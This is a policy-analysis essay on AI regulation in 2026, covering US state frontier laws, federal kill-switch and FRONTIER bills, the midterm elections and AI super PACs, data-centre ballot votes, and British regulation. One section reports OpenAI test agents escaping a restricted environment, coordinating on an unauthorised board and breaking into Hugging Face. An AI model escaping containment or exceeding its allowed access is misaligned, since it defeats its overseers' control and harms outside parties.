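New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law. The amendments removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. The law takes effect in January 2027.

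The bargaining over those changes took place after the legislators' public votes, as Culpepper's account of quiet politics would lead one to expect.

Illinois followed with SB 315. In June 2026 the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said Congress should "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It wanted to replace them with national standards on transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). All three states had Democratic governors and legislatures when they passed these laws. Concern is also widespread in Republican states, which suggests that party control matters at least as much as concern.

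In Utah, Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, which placed its heaviest duties on frontier developers earning at least $500 million a year. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later said he had withdrawn it.

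The committee vote suggests that Utah Republicans had no strong objection to the bill before the letter arrived. Legislators may have had other reasons to drop it, but they had a strong motive not to defy a president of their own party over an issue that few voters would remember. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. His defiance of the White House did not prevent him from winning, though there is no evidence that voters chose him because of his position on AI.

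HB 286 failed even though it included a plan to protect children, a cause that had been very effective in the Senate a year earlier. Industry opposition does not always succeed. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, asked Connecticut's Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

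In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills escaped from a restricted environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause on 21 July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board.

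The attack was nearly a textbook focusing event and a real but limited example of loss of control. Two days after OpenAI disclosed it, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. POLITICO's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled* (2026) noted that the bill came days after the disclosure, which could easily have led a casual reader to conclude that the attack had produced it.

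Lieu and Moran already had a proposal for an AI kill switch bill before the Hugging Face breach became public. The draft they posted is dated 13 July, three days before anyone outside the two companies could have read about the intrusion, as Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026) points out. They cited the attack only when they announced the bill on 23 July. The incident may have brought the announcement forward, and it certainly brought the bill more attention.

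The bill was drafted before the attack, as Kingdon would have expected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, was also ready. In *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, MacKenzie endorses the bill on the group's behalf and connects it with the attack.

The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to make covered companies keep the ability to slow down or shut off their systems. It would cover companies with a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned them at least $500 million in the previous year. These companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could have to pay $20 million a day.

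Yet the bill might not have covered the attack that brought it to public attention. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents ran on an unreleased model, and the attack began inside a test. The sponsors cited the attack to promote the bill but had evidently not revised their draft to address it.

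On 6 August Lieu said that further hacks by AI agents made it urgent to pass the AI kill switch bill that year, according to a news report on his office's page *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. By then House Democrats had elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, which may give him more influence over what the new House takes up in January.

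The attack did influence what legislators worked on next. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bills that would make the companies behind AI agents liable when the agents hack somebody, and a proposal from Senator Maria Cantwell to make developers promptly report any loss of control over an agent. In November, House members from both parties launched an AI safety caucus, which plans to quickly investigate AI malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond.

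### Bills in September, and an accord instead of a law

Senators made several attempts to regulate AI before the November election. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had a bill for an AI kill switch that companies, rather than the government, would control. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had an AI safety bill. Senators expected none of the three proposals to advance, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026).

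Kennedy planned to ask for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that an AI bill would be "impossible" before the election and probably also in the lame duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. His own proposal, the only one he thought the Senate could pass soon, also required the least of the companies.

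The Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, was meanwhile negotiating a more ambitious bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. As Stan (2026) explains in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would have required companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would have let the government block the release of unsafe models, though companies could have challenged a block in court. The draft would also have overridden state laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

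Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. Critics of the extinction message fear that it will draw attention away from present harms, but in this case a present harm took priority. On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that their talks had stalled and that the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

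That same day, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and the Associated Press described it as a form of self-policing.

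The accord asks for audits, which SB 53 does not. But a company could appoint an undemanding auditor, ignore the auditor's findings or leave the accord without paying a fine. The accord came five weeks before an election in which many voters thought the administration was not taking AI risks seriously, so political pressure is a plausible reason for the timing. The companies also had their own reasons, since voluntary promises might make a stricter law seem unnecessary.

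The accord does not seem to have satisfied the public quickly, if it was meant to. Reuters and Ipsos began their October survey the day after the signing, and most voters still faulted the administration's handling of the risks. Many of them had probably not heard of the accord, so the result does not show what they would have thought of its terms.

In September, Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. At the end of that month, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but Axios reported that its inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. Neither inquiry had led to a new rule by early December, though inquiries can uncover documents that help a later bill.

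### The FRONTIER Act and the dispute over preemption

The most detailed bipartisan proposal in the House is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July, the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require safety frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". Because this power covers internal use, it could apply to an unreleased model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

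This bill also began before the attack. Trahan and Obernolte had published a 269-page draft in early June. It defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws on developing AI models. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised its attention to loss of control but told Roll Call that it did not justify stopping states from passing safeguards.

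The dispute is about whether a federal law should be a ceiling or a floor. Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report an accident and a state gave them three. With a ceiling, developers everywhere would have 15 days. A floor would let the state keep its three-day limit but would override another state's 30-day limit. A floor is harder to apply when a state law is stricter in one respect and looser in another, for instance if it requires faster reports from fewer companies, because someone would have to decide which law protected people more.

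The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the frontier AI laws that states have passed. It would still allow other state laws, including those that protect minors.

Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, argues that companies need one set of rules for all 50 states and that conflicting rules cost small businesses most. The association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, and no independent group has produced the figure, so it deserves little weight. Conflicting rules are a real problem, but the frontier laws apply mainly to companies that can easily afford lawyers.

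Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines but leave states free to act on fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. In a debate with Schruers, he objected even to a temporary freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The dispute also makes company support for regulation harder to interpret. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026. A company might want such rules because it thinks AI is dangerous, or because a single moderate federal law would spare it a dozen stricter state ones. It could easily have both reasons. Its position on floor preemption would be better evidence of its motives, because a floor would create national rules but leave stricter state laws in place.

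On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a new version in which states could keep laws that protected people more than the federal one. The timing makes it less likely that she was yielding to pressure in her home state of Massachusetts, where Americans for Responsible Innovation had run advertisements against preemption in June. She kept the preemption clause when she introduced the bill in July and changed it only after Democrats had won control of Congress, when she had less need of Republican votes in the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the new version and that by 1 December Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

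### Sixty votes and a veto

Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of the 435 House seats in January. In the election that gave them these majorities, more than half of voters said in an exit poll that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Democrats will be able to choose which bills reach a vote, but at least four Republican senators would have to join every Democrat to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. If Trump then vetoed the bill, Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him, which means 11 Republican senators and, if every member voted, as many as 31 House Republicans.

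Trump has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. He could still sign a narrow bill, and Cruz said in November that he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk. But Republicans have so far wanted a federal law to override state laws, and many Democrats want it to set a minimum that states can exceed. A bill strong enough to satisfy safety groups may therefore fail in the Senate, and one that enough Republicans accept could lose Democratic votes.

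Democrats also disagree among themselves about how to proceed. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a special committee on AI because he thinks Congress has made too little progress. Some Democrats who will lead House committees have lobbied against a similar panel in the House because it would take away part of their work. Voters who want Congress to regulate AI are unlikely to know or care which committee writes the bill, so public concern does little to settle the dispute.

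Congress can also act without passing a separate AI law. It can investigate companies and decide how much money goes to government testing of AI models or to the Justice Department's lawsuits against states. Congress also has to negotiate spending with the president, but the government needs a budget in a way it doesn't need an AI safety law. Jones Walker therefore expects spending bills to contain some of the most consequential decisions on AI.

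On 9 November the Senate passed the 60-vote mark on a related subject, voting 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would speed up infrastructure permits and protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. House leaders of both parties also supported adding limits on chip exports to China to the annual defence bill. Both measures had support beyond people who worry about AI, the first from builders who want faster permits and the second from opponents of China. A bill that only restrains frontier developers has fewer such allies.

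In Washington on 1 December, Fiefia, Schruers and Alan Butler, EPIC's director, discussed the prospects for a federal AI law. Schruers expected some progress, but Fiefia was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year, and Butler did not expect the president to sign one in that time. Fiefia said he would bring his bill back to Utah's legislature in its next session.

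## Money and votes in the 2026 midterm election

The midterm election of 3 November 2026 is the best test so far of whether Americans care enough about AI to vote on it. More than half of voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice, and dozens of communities voted to restrict data centres. But Trump was unpopular and people worried more about the economy, so AI was probably not the main reason Democrats won. The results provide almost no evidence about the fear of losing control of AI.

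### Two networks and their donors

Two networks of super PACs campaigned over AI policy. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First, which started a few months later to oppose it, wants stricter rules. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

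Leading the Future's largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First but did not allow it to spend the money on elections. A gift that pays for a group's other work can still free up money for campaigning.

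Published totals for the networks' spending differ widely, mainly because they count different things.

| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than $63 million | Public First's spending on the midterms, by its own count | NDTV Profit |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future's spending on the midterms | NDTV Profit |
| $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
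| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending on the primaries | Sledge |
| About $10 million | Leading the Future's spending on the general election | Stan |

The first two figures, both from NDTV Profit, add up to $117 million, which is $38 million more than the third figure of $79 million. The third figure covers only House and Senate races, so it leaves out state elections such as the race for governor of Florida, in which Leading the Future spent over $2 million. Counts like this usually also leave out salaries, polling and advertisements that discuss an issue without backing a candidate, but Public First's own total may include these costs. The $79 million is therefore a better guide to what AI super PACs spent directly on congressional races.

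By these figures, the side that wanted stricter rules spent at least as much as its opponents. But some of Leading the Future's donors also spent heavily elsewhere. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million during the campaign, mainly to Republicans. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the election. All three have many political interests besides AI, so it would be wrong to count these sums as spending on AI policy.

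### The Bores primary

About two-fifths of the networks' primary money went into one race, the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent just over $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The total for both sides in federal records is slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

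Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections, attacking candidates who favoured rules the industry disliked and helping the industry's allies in both parties. The strategy can work even if the money changes few results, because a politician who sees a colleague lose after such a campaign may decide to stay quiet about regulation.

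Bores's primary defeat is poor evidence that industry money can defeat a supporter of AI safety laws. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, almost twice the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against him, so he did not lose for lack of money. Lasher, who won, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not choose an opponent of regulation. Miller and colleagues write that Big Tech's money "buried" Bores, but they do not mention that Public First spent more to help him. The attacks may still have hurt him, since the spending in his favor need not have offset them.

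The campaign against Bores cost Leading the Future further donations from two of its backers. Brockman had given the network $25 million earlier in the year and planned to give another $25 million. After the primary, he faced what NDTV Profit calls "massive pushback" from OpenAI employees and backed out. In mid-October, Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again. The same month, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

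The donation that Brockman withdrew was about three times what the network had spent on defeating Bores. The order of events makes it plausible that OpenAI's staff changed his mind, though he may also have noticed that the network was becoming unpopular. If the staff did persuade him, they did so without winning over any voters or passing any law, which would fit Grace's argument that persuading a few people in the right places can be enough.

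### Why the win rates mean little

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 (85%) won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported the results. Public First backed 17 candidates, and 10 (59%) won. Leading the Future's win rate overstates its effectiveness, because in the general election it mostly supported candidates in safe seats, who would almost certainly have won without its help.

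Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candidate in a safe seat has a 97% chance of winning and one in a close race has a 45% chance. A network that backs 38 safe candidates and ten in close races should expect about 41 winners. A network that backs five safe candidates and 12 in close races should expect about ten. These totals match the real results, though the calculation assumes that neither network's money changed any votes.

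If the second network's money had raised the chances of its 12 close candidates from 35% to 45%, it would have added about one member to Congress. The first network would have added none but would still have had the better win rate.

A fairer measure would compare similar close races with and without the networks' money, but the networks entered few close races in the autumn. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. The main exception was in the final weeks, when super PACs with links to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. It is impossible to tell from one race whether the connection with the AI industry hurt Graham more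 than the money helped her.

Public First may have made more difference in a North Carolina primary, where it spent more than $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI. NDTV Profit describes her victory over a progressive challenger as narrow, but Miller and colleagues write that she won comfortably. If the race was close, the money could easily have decided it.

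Donations to candidates who are already likely to win may be intended to gain their goodwill. This can make sense for a group that mostly wants to stop laws, because blocking a bill takes fewer allies than passing one. But recipients do not always cooperate. Byron Donalds, the Republican whom Leading the Future backed for governor of Florida, supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

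### What the exit poll measured

Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in NBC News's exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. In the same poll, 76% of voters opposed a new data centre in their community and two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good.

News organisations disagree about the subject of the first question. Nazzaro and Frazin describe it as data centres, while The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* describes it as "AI and data centers". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a similar result for "AI data centers". The wording matters because a voter who feared superintelligence but had no opinion about data centres might have answered no to a question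 about AI data centres and yes to one about AI and data centres.

The CBS figure is probably not independent confirmation. In the 2025 elections, all the national news networks and the Associated Press relied on a single survey by the polling firm SSRS (2025). NBC again worked with other news organisations in 2026, according to a report on the poll in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026).

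Even if the question did mention both AI and data centres, the answers don't show what voters had in mind. A farmer who worries about his well, an illustrator who has lost clients to AI and a student who fears human extinction could all have called the issue a major factor. So could an electrician who voted for a candidate because of her promise to get a data centre built.

Voters could also call any number of issues a major factor. About nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) said that a majority had called data centres a top issue, but an issue can be a major factor for most voters and still rank below several others.

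On a different exit poll question, voters had to choose the most important problem facing the country from six options. The economy came first with 39%, followed by the state of democracy with 33%, immigration with 14%, health care with 8%, foreign policy with 4% and crime with 3%. AI was not an option, so the poll cannot show how many voters considered it the most important problem.

In pre-election surveys that compared AI or data centres with other issues, voters ranked them low. Wisconsin voters, for example, strongly opposed data centres but told Marquette University's pollsters that the cost of living, immigration and the economy mattered more. These findings are compatible with the 56%, because a voter's fourth concern can still be a major factor in her choice. The 23% who called the issue crucial are stronger evidence that it mattered.

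### Data centres on the ballot

Local ballot measures are better evidence of how much people cared about data centres, because voters made a decision instead of describing their motives. Lundry, who built a tracker of these measures, counted 47 in ten states (*Data Center Doldrums*, 2026). The side that wanted restrictions won 46. Ballotpedia and CNBC counted 41 measures, of which 40 went the same way. Both counts include 21 measures in Ohio and the same exception, so they differ in which measures they include from the other nine states.

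Most results were lopsided, with a median of about 77% of the vote for restrictions. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council had rezoned about 546 acres of farmland and other rural land for data centres. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote, and about 80% voted to overturn the rezoning, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. In Morgan County, Illinois, 88% voted for restrictions.

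These voters may have given up local tax revenue. In an earlier CBS poll, more people thought a data centre would help that revenue than thought it would hurt it. That makes the votes more meaningful than agreement with a pollster's statement about AI safety, which requires no sacrifice.

Harwood, North Dakota, was the only place where the restricting side lost. Its measure would have required a public hearing and an independent review for large industrial projects, and roughly three in four of the 430 voters rejected it. The text did not mention data centres. Lundry found that the restricting side averaged 76% in the 38 measures that used the words "data center" and 64% in the nine that did not. The measures also differed in content and location, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

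About 260,000 people voted on the 47 measures, compared with more than 100 million in each of the previous two midterms. The places were not typical either, since a town usually holds such a vote because residents or officials are already worried about a data centre. The national exit poll suggests that other towns would have voted the same way, but perhaps by smaller margins.

Politicians had noticed the opposition well before election day. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a Washington Post analysis of candidates' online posts, which went from mostly positive about data centres in 2024 to clearly negative in 2026. Republicans were even more negative than Democrats. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new data centre permits.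 Some permits still went through, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. Public concern about AI risk would have to put this kind of pressure on officeholders to affect regulation, but here the pressure was about where companies build rather than how safe their models are.

### The Democratic wave

Democrats would probably have won many seats without any dispute about AI. The president's party usually loses seats in a midterm. In July, Democrats already led by 43% to 37% among registered voters, according to Pew Research Center's *Midterm voting preferences by race and ethnicity, age, and other demographics* (2026). By November, 63% of voters disapproved of Trump's performance and 75% had a negative view of the economy.

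Opinions of Trump predicted how people voted far better than opinions of AI did. Voters who strongly disapproved of him favoured Democrats by 89 percentage points, according to The Pulse of NH's *ABC News Voter Polls explain how Democrats won the US House*. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area and still voted Republican. Aidan Yao of the Amundi Investment Institute nevertheless told Reuters that the election looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. This can seem reasonable because 56% of voters called AI and data centres crucial or major, only slightly fewer than the 60% who said they had voted partly to oppose or support Trump.

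The Republicans Graham and Abbott also lost, Graham with the data centre industry's support and Abbott after turning against new permits. National dislike of their party explains both defeats more easily than data centres do. However, Abbott may have changed his mind too late to convince voters. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said his pause on new permits was one "in name only" and promised a moratorium.

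The best evidence that data centres won Democrats some votes comes from a survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports that opponents of local data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%. Opponents were still more likely to favour Democrats when the analysis accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But the survey does not show whether people chose a Democrat because of data centres or adopted the view of a candidate they already liked.

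Even a small effect could have decided a close race. If data centres moved two voters in every 100 from the Republican to the Democrat, the margin would change by four points. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that a Hart Research poll for the campaign group Climate Power found Democrats 21 points ahead on AI data centres among battleground voters. Climate Power has an interest in that conclusion, and voters may prefer a party on an issue without voting for it because of that issue.

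### Electricity bills and billionaires

Lundry argues that the election was about affordability and that data centres were the part of that issue voters could see. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also links the measures to electricity costs and to local control. The cost of living weighed heavily on the election as a whole.

Bills are a weaker explanation for the opposition to data centres in particular. When people in the August survey explained their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and only 10% the cost of utilities. In October, 61% of likely voters in Georgia opposed more data centres, and their main reasons were the environment, the quality of life nearby, and water and electricity use, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Someone who first noticed the issue because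 of a high bill might still give the environment as the reason, but the answers do not support bills as the only explanation.

In the August survey, 13% mentioned a broad distrust of AI or the industry, but voters who expected AI to do more harm than good were more likely to oppose a local data centre. For some people, opposing a data centre at the ballot may have been the only way to vote against AI.

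Resentment of technology billionaires could also explain part of the result. About seven in ten voters said the economic system favours the wealthy, and those voters supported Democrats by about three to one. Musk spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. But many people who resent the rich were going to vote Democratic anyway, and Musk's closeness to Trump makes it hard to separate dislike of him from dislike of Trump.

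Resentment of billionaires would also be an unreliable source of support for AI safety laws. Public First and Leading the Future both rely largely on technology money, and both networks promote AI. A voter who mainly wants to reduce the power of rich technologists might prefer raising taxes or breaking up large companies to a law requiring safety tests.

### What the votes say about loss of control

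The published exit poll results don't measure fear of losing control of AI. The two-thirds of voters who expected AI to do more harm than good may have been thinking of jobs, children or false information. The share of voters who thought AI could get out of control was about the same in October 2026 as in August 2025, so this belief is unlikely to have caused a large swing in votes, although it may have mattered more to the people who already held it.

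Individual races are only slightly more informative. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, won a seat in Congress with help from Public First. So did Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who made his work on state AI laws central to his campaign. Their victories show that candidates can support strict AI rules and win, but Colorado's law covered decisions such as hiring, not loss of control. The Bores primary drew the most attention to frontier AI, but it could not test the issue because the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

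A few winners mentioned catastrophic risks from AI. In his victory speech, Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, accused technology leaders of building bunkers while they warned that their own AI might cause human extinction. His attack combined fear of AI with anger at the people who profit from it. He won decisively, but there is no way to know how much either theme contributed.

The election may still affect AI safety through what politicians believe it meant. Lau and colleagues write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, expects members of Congress to fear angry voters more than the industry's money. If he is right, bills on frontier AI could gain votes even from members whose constituents were thinking about data centres' water use and noise. But those members could also satisfy their constituents by restricting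 where companies build data centres and deciding who pays for the electricity, without regulating the models.

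## Britain and the European Union: where opinion and law diverged

Labour promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models, and in the general election of July 2024 it won 411 of the 650 seats in Britain's House of Commons, easily enough to pass such rules. By early December 2026 it had not introduced a frontier AI bill, although large majorities of the public wanted regulation. The European Union had rules for frontier models by then. But it began drafting its AI law before ChatGPT got most people thinking about AI, and in 2026, when concern was high, it delayed a different part of that law.

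### Nine in ten for a regulator

The best-known British figure is the 89% of people who support "an independent regulator for AI, equipped with enforcement powers". It comes from a nationally representative survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank that studies data and AI, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. Hersey (2025) notes in *UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* that the institute released the results in December 2025, a day after the technology minister had in effect ruled out an overarching AI bill for the foreseeable future.

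The wording does not specify what the regulator would do, which systems it would cover or what it would cost. Someone thinking of police cameras or a bank's lending software could support it without having any opinion on frontier AI.

In November 2024, an earlier survey by the research organisation NatCen put more specific questions to 3,513 UK residents. They came from a panel recruited by random sampling (NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*), which makes the results more reliable than those of a volunteer panel. Of those surveyed, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023 (the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 2025). Nearly nine in ten thought it important that the government or regulators could halt the use of seriously harmful AI products (Computer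 Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*).

A poll for the campaign group ControlAI dealt more directly with frontier AI. In its *2025 Poll Results*, 73% of Britons favoured halting the "quick development" of superintelligence. The word "quick" makes the figure hard to interpret, because some respondents may have wanted slower development rather than none. All of these polls measure how concerned people are about AI, rather than how important they think it is compared with other issues.

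### Why no bill came

Labour's manifesto promised binding regulation of the "handful" of companies at the frontier, according to Parker's *Great (public) expectations* (2025). The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's programme, was vaguer, saying only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Ministers then indicated that a draft bill would be ready by the end of 2024, and later that a consultation was coming. Neither had appeared by spring 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the new Trump administration.

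A lack of parliamentary time is the usual explanation for the missing AI bill, but it can't explain the omission by itself. LabourList's *King's Speech* (2026) lists the 37 bills that the government announced in May 2026, on subjects that included steel, railways, water and leasehold homes, and ministers still found room for a levy on overnight visitors. The speech also came during a leadership crisis, and Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July.

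In Britain, growth policy mattered more than public concern. The bill most relevant to AI in the May 2026 King's Speech was the Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test new products in "sandboxes", real settings with some rules relaxed. Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) called substantive AI legislation "conspicuous in its absence". When a member of the House of Lords asked about AI legislation on 16 July, the minister replied that the growth bill would help Britain seize the opportunities of AI.

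Ministers also had a theory of regulation that left out frontier AI. In a written answer in January 2026, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, said Britain should regulate the vast majority of AI systems "at the point of use". The medicines regulator would deal with AI in medicine, for example, and the financial regulator with AI in banks. This approach works badly for loss of control, which can happen before a developer releases a model, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

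A British law would also have limited reach because companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. It could set conditions for selling those models in Britain, but it could not easily control how a company in California trains or tests them. This gave ministers some reason to prefer an international agreement, though the European Union faced the same problem and legislated anyway.

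The AI companies also had close ties to the government. Matt Clifford, who wrote the government's AI action plan in 2025, took a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government what assessment it had made of conflicts of interest. In the autumn Budget, ministers announced a biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic and £100 million from the state, according to Nation.Cymru's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*.

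The government also depends on the companies for information. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) can test frontier models only because developers agree to provide them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release. A minister who wanted a strict law had to consider that the companies might become less helpful before it passed. This gives the companies the advantages that Culpepper found in quiet politics, since few voters knew that the bill was late. It does not prove that the companies asked for the bill to be dropped.

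### ControlAI's meetings

ControlAI tried to persuade legislators one at a time instead of waiting for voters to do it. In autumn 2024 it began contacting British parliamentarians, most of whom it had no connection with, and offering them a briefing on the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI. Two of its staff usually attended, and they then asked the politician to publicly support a campaign statement.

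ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the aim as "common knowledge". A legislator who privately worries about extinction may stay silent for fear of sounding foolish, but she has less to fear if she can see that a hundred colleagues have publicly shared the same worry. Only 14 of the first 140 briefings were for staff alone. Of the 140, 42% were for MPs, 35% for members of the House of Lords and 22% for members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

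ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* includes the claim that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", but its only request is that Britain keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. A Labour MP could therefore sign it without asking for anything beyond the party's manifesto.

By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, using the group's own figures, reports more than 160 meetings and a success rate of about 48.5% among politicians who did not already support the campaign. Even if all 160 meetings had been with such politicians, that rate would have produced only 78 signatures, so dozens of the 125 probably needed little persuading. The rate also excludes everyone who ignored the invitation, and politicians who accept a meeting about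 extinction are likely to be more open to the subject than their colleagues.

That rate is still high for a group of strangers with an alarming message. The Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the two chambers, so about 46 MPs, or 7% of the Commons, signed.

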